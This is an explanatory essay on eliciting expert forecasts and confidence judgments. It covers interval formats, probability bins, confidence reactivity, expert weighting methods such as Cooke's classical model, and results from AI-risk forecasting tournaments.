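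The length of rationales gives a rough test of whether writing them improves forecasts. People who wrote longer rationales were more accurate over a season (a correlation of 0.24), but the correlation between the length of a single rationale and the accuracy of its forecast was below 0.01. It would have been about 0.09 if length had followed the same pattern as the language model's score, whose correlation was 2.7 times larger for forecasters than for single forecasts. This suggests that long rationales come from committed people who keep their forecasts up to date, and that writing at length does little for the forecast it accompanies. Writing a short rationale could still help compared with writing none.

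The tournament randomly assigned some conditions, including teamwork. In the first year the organisers put some volunteers into teams of 15 to 20 and asked them to justify their forecasts to one another. Teams were clearly more accurate than people working alone, but the justifying may not be the reason, because team members also shared news, saw one another's forecasts and could correct one another's mistakes. Working in a team added only about 9 words to a rationale, fewer than training or process accountability did, yet it went with a larger gain in accuracy than either, so longer rationales don't explain the teams' advantage.

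A training experiment comes closer to testing whether better reasoning improves forecasts. The organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to a course on using comparison classes, averaging estimates and avoiding common biases. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who took it with 199 who didn't. The trained group wrote longer rationales (42.5 words against 29.0) with more facts, statistical reasoning and news, which are also found in accurate forecasters' rationales. Yet the two groups were almost equally accurate, scoring −0.12 and −0.13 on a scale where 0 is average.

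With about 200 people in each group, this comparison could have missed a modest gain, and the larger analysis by Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues did attribute a small gain to training. Both analyses also leave out people who wrote few or no rationales. If the training affected who wrote enough to be included, the remaining groups no longer provide a fair randomized comparison. Still, the result shows that teaching people to write more like good forecasters can greatly change their rationales while barely changing their accuracy.

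The same problem would arise in an experiment on compulsory rationales. Researchers would have to score every participant assigned, including those who typed a stock phrase, skipped questions or gave up, because counting only the people who wrote proper rationales would again compare careful forecasters with careless ones.

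## Does asking for a confidence level change the judgment?

A rationale shows how an expert reasoned, but rarely how far wrong she thinks she might be. The organiser needs a confidence report to learn that, and how he asks for it affects the answer. The table shows five common ways of asking about the cybercrime losses that Americans will report to the FBI in 2031. The answers are invented and all express the same view held by one expert.

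| Format | What the organiser asks | The expert's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely are losses to exceed $40 billion? | 30% |
| Range at a fixed confidence | Which two figures are you 80% sure the answer lies between? | $15 billion and $60 billion |
| Four-step question | What are the lowest and highest plausible values, your best guess, and the chance that your range holds the answer? | $20 billion, $50 billion, $30 billion, 60% |
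| Probability spread over bins | How would you divide 100 points among these bands? | 20 points below $20 billion, 50 between $20 billion and $40 billion, 30 above |
| Verbal rating | How confident are you in your estimate? | "Fairly confident" |

When the FBI publishes its figure, the organiser can check every answer except the last, "fairly confident", because the expert never said how often she expects to be right when she feels that way.

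### Why ranges at a fixed confidence are too narrow

In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people for figures such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight to find out why their 90% ranges so often miss the truth.

One possible cause is inconsistency. Someone whose ranges are the right width on average will make some too narrow and others too wide, and narrowing a range lowers its chance of containing the truth by more than widening it by the same amount raises that chance. If her errors follow a bell curve, halving the width of a 90% range cuts its chance of containing the truth to 59%, but making it 50% wider raises the chance only to 99%. If she did each equally often, her ranges would contain the truth 79% of the time.

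Soll and Klayman showed that inconsistency can produce overconfidence in this way, but they concluded that the main cause is that people give ranges too narrow for what they know. The ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. On the same bell curve, a 90% range of that width would contain the truth 49% of the time. Two-option questions produced much less overconfidence.

People seem to be better at judging how likely a range is to contain the answer than at producing a range for a given confidence level. In experiments reported in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004), overconfidence almost disappeared when people estimated the chance that a given range held the answer, although the same ranges were too narrow when people produced them for a set confidence level. This suggests that people don't know how wide a range should be for them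 to be 90% sure. A comment under *The case for overconfidence is overstated* mentions second-hand reports of unpublished findings that ranges given at 20% confidence are too wide. That would fit, but it is thin evidence.

### The four-step question

The four-step question uses this difference. The expert chooses her own range and then judges how likely it is to contain the true value, so she never has to produce a range to match someone else's percentage.

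*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) compared asking experts for their own confidence level with a three-point question, which asks for a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, with the confidence level set by the organiser. Epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across three studies, 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, so the experts were still overconfident, but much less so than earlier research would suggest.

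In the two studies that compared the formats, experts did better with four steps, by 0.61 standard deviations. The studies included only 58 experts in total, and the margin of error ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true gain could be negligible or very large.

For example, the expert in the table first gives $20 billion as the lowest plausible figure, perhaps because AI might help defenders more than criminals. She then gives $50 billion as the highest, in case cheap voice cloning makes fraud much easier. Her best guess is $30 billion, and she is 60% sure that the range contains the answer. A colleague has the same best guess but is 90% sure that the answer is between $25 billion and $40 billion.

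Their ranges aren't comparable yet, because they claim different levels of confidence. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, had this problem when 76 people estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They converted every range to 80% confidence by stretching or shrinking each side in proportion:

new lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 80 / stated confidence

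new highest = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 80 / stated confidence

| Expert | Original range | Stated confidence | Range at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20 billion to $50 billion | 60% | $16.7 billion to $56.7 billion |
| Colleague | $25 billion to $40 billion | 90% | $25.6 billion to $38.9 billion |

Stretching has made the first expert's range three times as wide as her colleague's, up from twice as wide. It can also produce impossible figures. If someone gave a lowest value of $5 billion, a best guess of $30 billion and a confidence of 50%, the formula would put the bottom of the range at minus $10 billion. Hemming and colleagues cut such ranges off at the limit of what is possible.

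The formula is only approximate. If errors follow a bell curve, a perfectly calibrated expert's 60% range, once converted to an 80% range, contains the truth 74% of the time, so she looks overconfident. A 95% range converted the same way contains the truth 90% of the time, so the expert looks too cautious. Hemming and colleagues chose the formula for simplicity. They used it mainly to let panellists compare ranges before revising them, and told people to correct any converted range that didn't express their view. But they also scored people on the converted ranges, where the distortion matters more.

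Arithmetic also can't correct a bad answer to the fourth question. If the colleague's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, his range should be much wider, but the formula makes it narrower. In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron says he thinks no mathematical fix for narrow ranges will work consistently, although some psychological ones might help a lot.

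The nine specialists in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the project described earlier, also varied greatly in how confident they were in assessing their own uncertainty. One expert may therefore give a wider range than another because she is more cautious about ranges in general, not because she knows less about cyberattacks.

The four steps also don't define "best guess". Hemming and colleagues note that it could mean an average, a midpoint or the most likely value, and that experts aren't asked how the remaining probability divides between values below and above their range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* treats the best guess as the most likely value. Cybercrime losses could turn out far higher than expected but can't fall below zero, so their most likely value will usually be lower than their average. An expert who gives her average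 when the organiser expects the most likely value will therefore push the final estimate up.

### Spreading probability over the whole scale

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, suspected that people give ranges that are too narrow because they never consider extreme values. To correct this, they show people the whole scale, divided into bins, and ask them to give each bin a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. They then work out a 90% range by starting with the most probable bin and adding its neighbours until the total reaches 90%.

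They tested this in three experiments, with 103, 116 and 334 people. The table shows how often the 90% ranges contained the truth.

| What people estimated | Range given directly | Range worked out from bins |
|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 74% | 88% |
| High temperature in Washington, DC, a month ahead | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

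The bins improved the ranges every time, but the ranges came close to 90% only in the first experiment. The improvement came largely from making the ranges wider. For the presidents, the average range grew from 18 years to 36.

In the Pittsburgh experiment, people also gave a low and a high limit separately, with a 5% chance that the temperature would fall below the first and a 5% chance that it would exceed the second. These ranges were slightly wider on average than those from the bins, but they contained the true temperature no more often than the ordinary 90% ranges. Some were very wide and others too narrow, so the extra width was often in the wrong ranges.

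The bins also affect the answer. In the Washington experiment, people who saw twenty bins ended up with narrower ranges than people who saw ten, because the bins were smaller and people didn't spread their probability over enough of them to compensate. Haran and colleagues also note that people may take the ends of the scale as a hint about which answers the researchers consider reasonable. An AI survey whose top bin starts at 1,000 deaths could get different answers from one whose top bin starts at a million.

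Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, raise a more serious objection. When people see a row of empty bins, they may feel obliged to put something in most of them, even bins for values they think are impossible. Their ranges would then widen even though they were no less confident.

Hu and Simmons ran ten studies of whether spreading probability over bins changes people's confidence in their predictions. In one, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then spread probability over bins of possible scores, some gave a 90% range, and some did neither. Everyone then rated their confidence, estimated the chance that their prediction was within five points, and chose between a sure 20 cents and a chance of 40 cents if they were right. Hu and Simmons expected the bins to lower confidence, but across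 the ten studies the bins usually raised it and sometimes made no difference. Putting most of the probability near their first guess seems to make people more confident in that guess. Similarly, giving supporting reasons did not make Koriat's volunteers less confident.

Both findings can be true. Bins produce ranges that contain the truth more often, which helps an organiser who needs ranges, but they don't make people doubt their best guess. In the football study, the width of people's ranges was almost unrelated to their willingness to bet on their predictions, so width is a poor measure of how sure people feel.

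It is less clear whether bins teach people anything. In the experiment on presidents, people who had used bins for the first eight questions gave ordinary 90% ranges averaging 21 years on the next eight, compared with 16 years for people who hadn't used bins yet. Haran and colleagues took this to mean that people had learned to consider more possibilities. Hu and Simmons ran what they consider a cleaner test and couldn't reproduce the effect.

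Organisers who want to identify good forecasters may do better to fix the probabilities and ask for the values. For example, an expert might name the figure that losses have a 5% chance of falling below, then the figures for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues had 1,147 people forecast 36 quantities, such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble, both by naming values and by assigning probabilities to bins. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and last of the five forecasting surveys was 0.58 when they named values, but only 0.26 when they used bins. Naming values also confused more people. Some gave figures that went down as the probabilities went up, which is impossible. Organisers could catch such mistakes by hand in a survey of a few dozen AI experts, but a large survey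 would need software that rejects them.

### When rating one's confidence changes the next answer

Asking experts how confident they are might change their answers. Psychologists call this reactivity, meaning a change caused by the act of measuring.

In *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, Double and Birney (2019) studied whether asking people for their confidence changes their judgments, using a reasoning test in which people work out the missing piece of a visual pattern. In the first experiment, 102 people tried 12 puzzles. After each puzzle, some rated their confidence in their answer, while the others did an unrelated task, judging whether two coloured squares matched. Half of the people who judged the squares were asked how "confident" they were that the squares matched, and the other half were asked "to what extent" they matched.

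The three groups had nearly the same average scores, between 6.9 and 7.2 out of 12. But among people who had predicted beforehand that they would do well, those who rated their confidence in their answers scored higher than those who rated only how closely the squares matched. Asking about confidence in the squares had a similar effect, though it fell just short of statistical significance. Double and Birney think that the word "confident" reminds people how able they believe they are.

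The second experiment, with 121 people, replaced one of the questions about squares with "How likely is it that you answered the previous item correctly?" The groups' average scores again didn't differ significantly. This time, people who expected to do badly scored lower when asked how confident they were, but asking how likely they were to be right made no detectable difference.

Double and Birney conclude that asking people how "likely" they are to be right, instead of how "confident" they are, removes the problem. Their evidence doesn't firmly support this, because the groups given the two wordings didn't differ significantly. The benefit to self-confident people was clear only in the first experiment, and the harm to unsure people only in the second. Rewording may also make the ratings less accurate, since confidence ratings matched people's right and wrong answers more closely than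 likelihood ratings did (a correlation of 0.68 against 0.44).

Other studies disagree about whether there is any effect. *Sophisticated Statistics Cannot Compensate for Method Effects If Quantifiable Structure Is Compromised* reports that senior managers did worse on a 36-item version of the same kind of test when they rated their confidence after each item. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Do Confidence Ratings Reactively Modify Children’s Academic Assessment Performance?*, followed schoolchildren for three years and found no effect. On simple perceptual tasks, earlier experiments suggested that ratings slow people down but hardly change their accuracy. *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* reports a newer experiment in which ratings given after the answer affected neither speed nor accuracy.

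Double and Birney cite meta-analyses of practices related to confidence reporting. In 94 studies of thinking aloud, people who simply voiced their thoughts performed no differently, while people who had to explain them did better. Another meta-analysis found that when people rated how well they had learned pairs of words, their memory improved for related words but not for unrelated ones.

The risk is probably small for an AI survey. If experts rate their confidence after giving an estimate, the rating can affect only later questions, unless they go back and change the estimate. The effect would be most worrying in a long survey that asks experts about subjects outside their own field. An economist answering questions about biological weapons, for example, might feel less able each time the survey asks how confident she is. The fourth step usually asks experts how "confident" they are in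 their range, but nobody has shown that this harms their estimates, and the puzzles in these experiments were a very different task.

### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

Some organisations ask experts for both a probability and a confidence rating on the same judgment. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses set phrases for probabilities, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Its authors separately rate their confidence in a finding on five levels, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how much the experts agree. They may omit the confidence rating if it is high or very high and the finding has a probability.

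US intelligence agencies also use set phrases for likelihood, and they report low, moderate or high confidence based largely on the quality of their sources. Their "very likely" means 80% to 95%, so a reader who knows the IPCC's scale would take it to mean a higher probability.

Both systems separate an event's likelihood from how well founded the estimate is, but readers may confuse the two. Suppose an analyst writes that she has low confidence in her judgment that a major AI-assisted attack is likely. She means that an attack is probably coming but that her sources are poor. A hurried reader may conclude that an attack is unlikely. The US intelligence standard tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid this confusion. The rule shows that the agencies take the problem seriously, but not how often it occurs.

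Small probabilities are even easier to misread. If a panel gives a catastrophe a 2% chance with low confidence, one reader may dismiss the figure as a guess, while another may worry that the true risk is far above 2%. The first reader overlooks that an uncertain estimate of a small risk has much more room to rise than to fall.

The IPCC bases its confidence ratings partly on agreement, which would also work badly for a Delphi panel. Another round could bring the panelists closer together, and so raise their confidence rating, without making their judgments more accurate.

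### The range and the best guess

Nearly all of the gains from these formats are in people's ranges rather than their best guesses. In all three of Haran's experiments, the middle of the range from the bins was no closer to the truth than the middle of the range people gave directly. The middle of a range isn't always the best guess, but it should have moved towards the truth if considering every possible value had taught people something new about the likeliest one.

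The four-step question asks for the extremes first, which is also supposed to improve the best guess, but the order seems to make little, if any, difference to how accurate that guess is.

In the Great Barrier Reef study, one participant made a large correction to his best guess during the discussion between rounds. He had estimated that observers would count 60 crown-of-thorns starfish, a coral-eating species, on an average two-minute survey of one reef. After looking at the data again, he realised his mistake and changed his answer to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Hemming and colleagues also found that two of their 14 questions were ambiguous and had probably caused much of the disagreement over the answers. Asking for wider ranges would have hidden such misreadings, because a wide enough range contains the truth even if the person who gave it misunderstood the question.

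Hemming and colleagues score the width of ranges as well as how often they contain the truth, because a very wide range can be correct but uninformative. For example, an expert who said that cybercrime losses would be between zero and $10 trillion would almost certainly be right but would give the organiser no useful information.

A better-calibrated range can change a decision even when the best guess stays the same. Suppose the colleague's range of $25 billion to $40 billion is 40% as wide as it should be, like the worst ranges in Soll and Klayman's study. Widening both sides in proportion gives a range of $17.5 billion to $55 billion. His best guess is still $30 billion, but an insurer would now have reason to hold reserves against losses of $50 billion.

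## Should more confident experts count for more?

An organiser who has collected confidence reports could use them to decide whose answers matter most. Suppose three experts put the chance of a serious AI accident at 5%, 10% and 60%, and also rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The experts who said 5% and 10% each rate themselves 1, and the one who said 60% rates herself 4. A plain average gives

(5% + 10% + 60%) / 3 = 25%

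If each expert's rating becomes her weight, the answer is

(1 × 5% + 1 × 10% + 4 × 60%) / 6 = 42.5%

The forecast closer to an event's real probability gets the better Brier score on average. The midpoint of 25% and 42.5% is 33.75%, so the weighted figure of 42.5% is better only if accidents of this kind happen more than about a third of the time when experts answer like this.

If the experts' errors are unrelated and no expert leans high or low, the ideal weight for each expert is inversely proportional to the square of her typical error. Giving a confident expert four times the weight of each colleague is then ideal if her errors are typically half the size of theirs. It beats equal weighting only if her errors are less than about 70% of the size of theirs. The organiser therefore needs to know whether confidence ratings can identify experts who are that much more accurate.

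### Do confident people know more?

RAND hoped that self-ratings would identify the better-informed members of a Delphi panel. In several of his almanac experiments, Dalkey had students rate their confidence or competence, usually from 1 to 5. The students who rated themselves highly were never more accurate as a group than the whole panel. The correlation between students' ratings and their accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.65 across groups.

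Dalkey, Brown and Cochran returned to this question in RAND's *The Delphi Method, III*. Eisbernd's 1974 study for the US Air Force, *The Use of the Delphi Method Within the Defense Department*, summarises what appears to be this work. It reports that choosing people who rated themselves as experts made a panel substantially more accurate, but only if there were at least seven experts and seven non-experts and their self-ratings differed by at least one point in five. A panel of three is too small to meet these conditions.

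Eisbernd also describes a demonstration at a conference in the 1960s. From 100 volunteers, the organisers chose the 23 who rated themselves most expert and asked when fusion power would compete commercially with hydroelectric power. Their final median was 1990. For the panel's answer, the organisers used the median of the eight who rated themselves highest, which was between 1987 and 1988. Fusion still can't compete with hydroelectric power, so using only those eight moved the forecast slightly further from the truth. One question proves little, but AI panels answer questions of this kind.

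Professional experts have a similar problem. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) ran six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as epidemiology and ecology. Participants introduced themselves, then privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions from their own field. Self-ratings and colleagues' ratings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.85), even in workshops where most people had just met and had heard each other talk about their careers for only about a minute.

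Those shared expectations were a poor guide to accuracy. In the final round of answers, the correlation between an expert's standing and her accuracy ranged from 0.47 in the expected direction to 0.12 in the opposite direction, and none of the six correlations was statistically significant. But the groups had only 13 to 25 members, so the tests could have missed a real relationship. Weighted by group size, the correlations average about 0.18 in the expected direction. Standing probably carries some information about accuracy, but far too little to justify giving one expert four times another's weight.

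Burgman and colleagues also report that the group's average was usually at least as accurate as its most highly regarded member. But they compared the group's answers after discussion with the individual's answers before it, and discussion made people more accurate, so the comparison favours the group.

The largest body of evidence is from the geopolitical tournament. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years. Along with each probability, forecasters rated their expertise on the question from 1 to 5. In the third year, they instead rated their confidence in the forecast, from "not at all" to "extremely". Neither rating was strongly related to accuracy or calibration.

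One reason is that people use rating scales differently. In the second year, forecasters placed themselves in one of five equal bands of expertise relative to everyone else answering the question. Accurate placements would have averaged 3, but the average was 2.44, so forecasters tended to underrate their expertise relative to others. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* reports that forecasts taken from intelligence reports were well calibrated and distinguished well between events that happened and those that didn't, but were underconfident. On a panel of cautious and bold analysts, weighting by confidence would favor the bold ones whether or not they knew more.

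Knowledge can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. Moore and colleagues cite a 1965 study by Oskamp, in which psychologists who read more of a patient's life history became surer of their diagnoses but not correspondingly more accurate. An AI researcher who follows every new model release might be in the same position when she forecasts AI's effects on society.

Weighting by the width of people's ranges has the same weakness. The two cybercrime experts in the previous section had 80% ranges of $40 billion and $13.3 billion. An organiser who treats those widths as the experts' typical errors would give the expert with the narrow range nine times the weight. If his range is narrow because he is overprecise, he gets the extra weight because of his mistake. Experts who know how the organiser sets the weights also have a reason to exaggerate their confidence.

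### Do people know which of their own answers are good?

Confidence is much more informative for comparing one person's answers with each other. The tournament forecasters' probabilities were confidence reports, and they were accurate on average: forecasters gave a 65.4% chance to the outcome they thought most likely, and that outcome happened 63.3% of the time. Individual forecasters gave high probabilities on some questions and low ones on others, and their forecasts came true at roughly the rates they stated.

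Confidence no longer matched accuracy at the top of the scale. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, but those made with complete certainty, 7.8% of the total, came true only 84% of the time. Extreme forecasts made soon after a question opened did worst. Weights that rose steadily with confidence would therefore have given the most influence to forecasts made with complete certainty, which were less reliable than those made with 95% confidence.

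These forecasters also had advantages that most AI experts lack, including regular accuracy scores and questions that usually resolved within a year. Some had an hour of training on probability, which cut the overconfidence of people working alone from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0, mostly by making them less confident. Extra years in the tournament didn't improve calibration.

Self-ratings are also useful to the organiser when averaged across a panel. Dalkey couldn't pick out the best people by their self-ratings, but he found that panels made smaller errors on questions where their average self-rating was higher. Two groups answering the same questions also tended to feel sure about the same ones, with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation between a panel's average self-rating and its error strengthened from −0.46 to −0.60 when Dalkey and Brown moved from almanac questions to short-range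 predictions.

The spread of first-round answers also predicted error, and combining it with the self-ratings worked slightly better than using either alone. On questions where the average rating was 3 or higher, the typical error in Dalkey's experiments was a factor of 1.15 when answers were close together and about 4.8 when they were widely scattered, though few questions fell into the scattered group. An organiser can thus use self-ratings to judge which of a panel's answers to trust, even if she can't use them to identify the more reliable panellists.

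### When most people are wrong

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) studied when the more confident of two people is right. He paired people who never met and took the more confident partner's answer to each question. He first put everyone's confidence ratings on a common scale, so that people who always sound sure had no advantage.

In one experiment, 38 people judged which of two displays contained an odd item, without discussing their answers. The more confident answer in each pair of people was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the pair's better member. Taking the most confident answer from three people raised accuracy to 71.9%.

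Koriat then analysed experiments in which people judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. The experiments included many pairs chosen to mislead most people.

| Type of question | Better member of the pair | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people were right | 82.5% correct | 85.9% | 79.2% |
| Most people were wrong | 26.6% correct | 19.9% | 31.9% |

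When most people were wrong, following the more confident answer was worse than following either partner alone, and following the less confident answer would have been best. Koriat found the same reversal with general-knowledge questions. The surer person is more likely to be right about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, but more likely to be wrong about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney. *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) reports the same pattern.

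He explains this by supposing that people draw clues from a shared pool and feel confident when their clues agree. Suppose that 70% of the clues about Australia's capital point to Sydney, and that each person thinks of three. About 78% of people will choose Sydney because most of their clues favour it, and 44% of them will have three clues that agree. Of the 22% who choose Canberra, only 12.5% will have three clues that agree. The people who are wrong therefore feel surer on average, although everyone has judged their own clues honestly.

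Choosing the more confident answer has a similar but weaker effect when both answers come from the same person. Koriat had people repeat the lines and shapes tasks a week later and kept the more confident of each person's two answers. When most people were right, this raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.5%. When most people were wrong, accuracy fell from 25.0% to 24.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing between one person's answers helps less because they tend to share errors.

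Koriat notes that someone who can't tell which questions mislead most people will generally gain by following the more confident answer, because most people are right on most questions. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig asked in the British magazine The Psychologist whether any cues could show in advance which problems mislead the crowd. Without such cues, anyone who follows the more confident answer is assuming that the common view is correct.

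The common view about AI has been wrong at least once, when it underestimated recent progress. If the people who shared that view were also the most confident, weighting by confidence would have made the combined forecast less accurate. Nobody seems to have checked whether they were. Koriat's tasks also had only two possible answers, and participants had no public position to defend. Some of the most confident people in the debate about AI risk are dissenters, such as the expert in the example who says 60%, and Koriat's results don't show whether confident dissenters tend to be right.

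### Weighting by test scores

Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find the accurate experts is to test them. The risk analyst Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their test results. Experts answer questions from their field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a low figure that she thinks has a 5% chance of being above the truth, a middle figure with a 50% chance, and a high figure with a 95% chance. If she is calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her low figure, 45% between the low and middle, 45% between the middle and high, and 5% above the high.

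The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, fit this pattern as poorly as she did. If sᵢ is the share of the N true answers that fell in each band and pᵢ is the expected share, the method calculates

2N × sum of sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and looks up the chance of a larger value in the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow her ranges are. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight at all. A narrow range therefore earns influence only if the expert has shown that her narrow ranges tend to contain the truth.

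The table applies the formula to two invented experts who each answered ten test questions. The bottom row shows the second expert's score without one of the questions he got badly wrong.

| Expert | Truth below low figure | Between low and middle | Between middle and high | Above high figure | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.014 |
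| Second, one miss removed | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.063 |

If their ranges are equally narrow, ten questions are enough to give the first expert nearly fifty times the second's weight.

Weights like these are bound to look good on the questions used to set them, so a fair test has to score the combined answer on other questions. Researchers disagree about what such tests show. Lin and Cheng (2008) examined 28 studies that used the classical model and found that performance weights did significantly better than equal weights, although their advantage shrank on questions that weren't used to set them. Lin and Cheng (2009) then removed one test question at a time from 40 studies, set the weights on the rest and predicted the missing answer. They found no significant difference between performance weights and equal weights.

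Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. For example, when the organiser removes a question that the second expert in the table got badly wrong, his calibration score rises from 0.014 to 0.063, so he gets more than four times as much weight in predicting the answer to that question. In real studies, removing one question often changes an expert's score by a factor of three or more.

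Cooke is right about the bias, but the same arithmetic is also a problem for his method when there are few test questions. If one question out of ten can change an expert's influence fourfold, much of that influence depends on luck. Equal weights may give poor judges too much influence, but they don't change with the choice of test questions, and experts can't increase their own weight by sounding confident.

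For AI, the harder problem is finding suitable test questions. Burgman and colleagues suggest drawing on unpublished results and data from past cases, and recommend using the same kind of questions the experts will have to answer. Such questions can be written about benchmark scores or reported cybercrime. Scores on geopolitical questions would be a poor substitute, since they would have favoured the superforecasters, who were among the furthest off on AI progress. Nobody has a track record relevant to predicting a catastrophe before 2050.

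Even with equal weighting, the organiser still has to choose how to combine the answers. The three experts' forecasts have a mean of 25% but a median of 10%, which would not change if the most confident expert raised her forecast from 60% to 99%.

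## What have AI forecasts and risk surveys learned from asking for reasons?

Since 2022, several projects have asked AI experts to give written reasons with their forecasts or risk ratings. None of those described here randomly assigned some experts to skip the writing, so none can show whether writing made people more accurate. But the organisers can see whether people changed their minds after reading one another's arguments, and some of the forecasts can now be checked against what happened. The written reasons also show that experts understood some questions differently.

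### Arguing about extinction

Of the AI forecasts and risk surveys, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, asked participants for the most argument. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They forecast in four stages, first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's summary of its reasoning.

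The experts and superforecasters hardly moved towards each other on AI. At the end of the tournament, the median expert gave about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. In their report, the organisers called it a puzzle that participants had not converged after months of debate and millions of words, despite having incentives to persuade each other.

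In the earlier geopolitical tournament, people who changed their forecasts after reading rationales usually improved them, perhaps because a rationale gave them a recent fact they had missed. People who disagree about extinction by 2100 probably know many of the same facts but draw different conclusions, so reading a rationale gives them less reason to change their forecasts.

In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues describe a smaller, more intensive exercise with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts on AI or related risks, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other.

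The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. Naming a crux is a stricter demand than writing a rationale, because the organiser can check whether the numbers fit together. Suppose someone at 20% gives an event a 25% chance, and says that she would raise her estimate to 35% if it happened. She must then be willing to lower it to 15% if it doesn't:

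0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15% = 20%

One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether independent testers would conclude before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the two groups. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years, giving median probabilities of 40% and 30% that AI would severely harm humanity. Much of their disagreement was apparently about how soon such harm might come, which the estimates for 2100 alone could not have shown.

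### Scoring the tournament's forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved, including four on AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
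| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row were a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters would have an average Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. But the four errors probably share one cause, since anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong. These errors are strong evidence that both groups underestimated AI progress, but much weaker evidence that experts forecast AI better than superforecasters do.

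The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. So the forecasters weren't cautious about all technology, and making all their technology forecasts more optimistic would have worsened these errors while correcting the others.

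Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Those rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. It may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it was no more accurate than extending the trend. The gain over the typical individual came from combining forecasts. We can't tell from the tournament whether the months of argument added to it, because every participant took part in them.

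The institute also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk deserved more trust. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero, so accuracy gave organisers little reason to favour either the more worried or the less worried forecasters.

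### Monthly forecasts with reasons

The institute asks for less argument in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), but it surveys the panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, with superforecasters and members of the public answering the same questions. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and their rationales averaged 92 words. Superforecasters wrote more than 100 words in 47% of their rationales, compared with 25% for experts.

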